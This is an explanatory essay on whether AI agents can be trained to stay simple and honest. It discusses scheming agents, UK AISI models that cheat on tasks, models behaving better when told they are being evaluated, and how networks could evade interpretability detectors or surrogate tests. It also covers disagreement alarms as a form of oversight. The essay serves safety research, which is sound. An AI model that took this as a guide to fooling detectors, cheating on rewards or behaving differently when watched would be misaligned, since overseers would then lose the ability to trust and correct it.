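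Scheming may also take extra parameters, because a schemer has to work out why doing well in training serves its goal and when to stop pretending. Those parameters could easily cancel a saving of 50. Carlsmith also thinks the argument has strange implications. If training strongly favored the simplest goal, an agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize the amount of hydrogen in the universe because that goal happened to be simpler.

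On these estimates, an ordinary preference for simplicity gives little reason to expect either kind of agent. The imitability reward barely changes this, because it rewards simple actions in tested states, and a schemer can take the same actions as an honest agent. A penalty on the mechanism, such as one that removes most of a network's connections, could do more. If scheming needs extra calculation, the penalty would apply even while the agent behaves well. But as in the warehouse, training would still keep the extra calculation if it increased the reward by more than the penalty.

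### Training on interpretability measures

A common objection to training on any interpretability measure is that a network can improve its score either by gaining the property the measure is supposed to detect or by changing in a way that makes the measure unreliable. The readability test became unreliable in this way for SoLU neurons. Developers who train on a measure may also lose their best way of noticing that it has failed.

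Supporters reply that the two effects needn't happen at the same speed. Suppose a detector reads a network's internal activity and catches 99% of shortcuts, with no false alarms. The network makes 1,000 attempts at some problems and takes a shortcut in half of them, so the detector misses five shortcuts. If all 500 honest attempts succeed, 505 attempts earn full reward, and 99% of them are honest. Training will then mostly reinforce honest work.

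The reply is much weaker when the problems are hard. If only 2% of honest attempts succeed, as in the UK AISI experiments, there are ten honest successes alongside the five undetected shortcuts. A third of what training reinforces is then behaviour the detector misses, and that share can grow as the network repeats what worked. So training on a detector might be safe for easy problems and dangerous for hard ones, even if the detector is equally accurate on both.

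How the measure enters training also matters. In reinforcement learning, it can only favour some of the network's existing attempts over others. But if the detector's output is part of the loss, gradient descent can find the smallest internal change that lowers that output. If the detector measures activity in one direction, the network can usually avoid it more easily by rotating that activity slightly than by dropping a complicated behaviour. RAIL blocks gradients from the task reward for a related reason.

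Whether an agent can improve its score without becoming easier to imitate depends on the method. Comparing its outputs directly with the simple program's measures imitability exactly in the tested states, so the agent can't fool the test there. Tree regularization is more vulnerable because the network trains on a surrogate's estimate of the tree's size. Training could lower that estimate by moving the network's weights to values where the surrogate is wrong, which is one more reason to retrain the surrogate often.

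Developers can also reward explanations that match the agent's behaviour. Counterfactual Simulation Training, for example, rewards reasoning that helps a simulator predict other answers. UK AISI tried something similar with its cheating models. It left the KL penalty in place and subtracted 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning didn't match the code, compared with a reward of 4 for a successful cheat. The models kept cheating, but their reasoning became almost completely faithful. However, UK AISI used the same language-model judge to apply the penalty and measure the improvement, so the models might partly have learned to satisfy that judge. It was also unsure what side effects such training might have.

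### Repairing the measure

The obvious fix is to penalize the largest distance in any tested state instead of the average. The penalty for a rare departure is then λ·D, however small d is. In the warehouse, false deliveries gain the agent 0.1 and incur a penalty of 2λ, so any λ above 0.05 stops them, whereas the average penalty needed a λ above 500.

This penalty also has a flaw, because it depends only on the agent's largest departure from the program. Once the agent makes one departure, others of the same size add nothing to the penalty. At λ = 0.06, the penalty is 0.12, which is more than the robot gains from either departure alone. But if it makes both, it gains 0.15 and the penalty is still 0.12, so training can leave both in place. And if the distance only records whether the two disagree, an agent that differs from its program in one state gets the same penalty as one that differs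 in every state, so the penalty doesn't reward gradual improvement. Wu and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they penalized only the worst region of a network's inputs.

A compromise is to average over the worst 1% of tested states. Once the robot has given up the shorter route, false deliveries make up a hundredth of those states, so their penalty is 0.02λ, and λ only has to exceed 5. The agent still gets credit for removing some of its departures. But like the maximum, this average covers only tested states.

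A second system could search for states in which the agent and the program disagree and add them to the test. If the search finds enough broken scanners to make up a tenth of the tested states, the average penalty for false deliveries at λ = 8 rises from 0.0016 to 1.6, far more than the agent earns from them. Unlike in the guarded diamond problem, nobody has to judge whether the agent is right, because the second system can run the agent and the program on the same state and compare their actions.

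However, the search can only find a departure if it can produce the state where it occurs, so it may miss one that depends on a secret password or on a real event that a simulation can't reproduce. An agent might also recognize that it is in a test. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their cheating models it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour in misalignment tests more than telling it to act ethically did. They tried this on only two models and aren't confident in the effect. If the effect is real, adding more artificial tests could teach an agent to follow its program whenever the situation looks artificial.

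Developers can also keep some measures of simplicity out of training. They might train an agent to match trees of depth four, then fit another kind of program to it in states that training never used. If agreement is much lower there, the agent has probably become easier to imitate only on the measure used in training. Testing on new states of the same kind reveals only part of the problem. The copies of the bracket models looked faithful on new examples with familiar arrangements but failed when the arrangements changed.

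Whether it is better to hold a test back or train on it depends on what happens to the agents that fail. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce sound agents, 40% produce agents whose hidden complexity the test catches, and 10% produce agents whose hidden complexity it misses. If the developer discards every agent that fails and trains again until one passes, the final agent is sound 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, of the time. If the developer trains on the test instead, some of the agents that would have failed become sound, and others just learn to pass. Training on the test is worse if more than one in six of the agents that would have failed just learn to pass.

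This assumes the runs are independent. If the developer adjusts the training method after every failure, the test gradually becomes part of training anyway. Discarding agents is also expensive, since at these rates getting one that passes takes an average of 1.7 full training runs.

Deploying the program in place of the network avoids the concealment problem most completely, because the network no longer acts. The false deliveries stop unless the program also produces them. But the developer loses every useful way the network departed from the program, and a program with hundreds of rules could still contain behaviour that nobody notices.

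A developer who needs the network's performance could deploy the network and use the program as an alarm. At each decision, software would run both and alert someone if they disagreed. This also works in untested states, since the program can respond to whatever the agent meets. An ordinary agent that disagrees with its program 10% of the time would raise 1,000 alarms in 10,000 decisions, far too many to investigate. The warehouse robot would raise about one, and it would concern the broken scanner. The averaged penalty tends to leave only the most profitable departures from the program, which helps here, provided that overseers use the program to check the agent and not as proof that the agent is simple.

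An alarm that goes off when the agent and the program disagree will miss any mistake they both make. It also needs a person or another system to tell good departures from the program from bad ones. If the program took over at every disagreement, the result would be the same as deploying the program alone.
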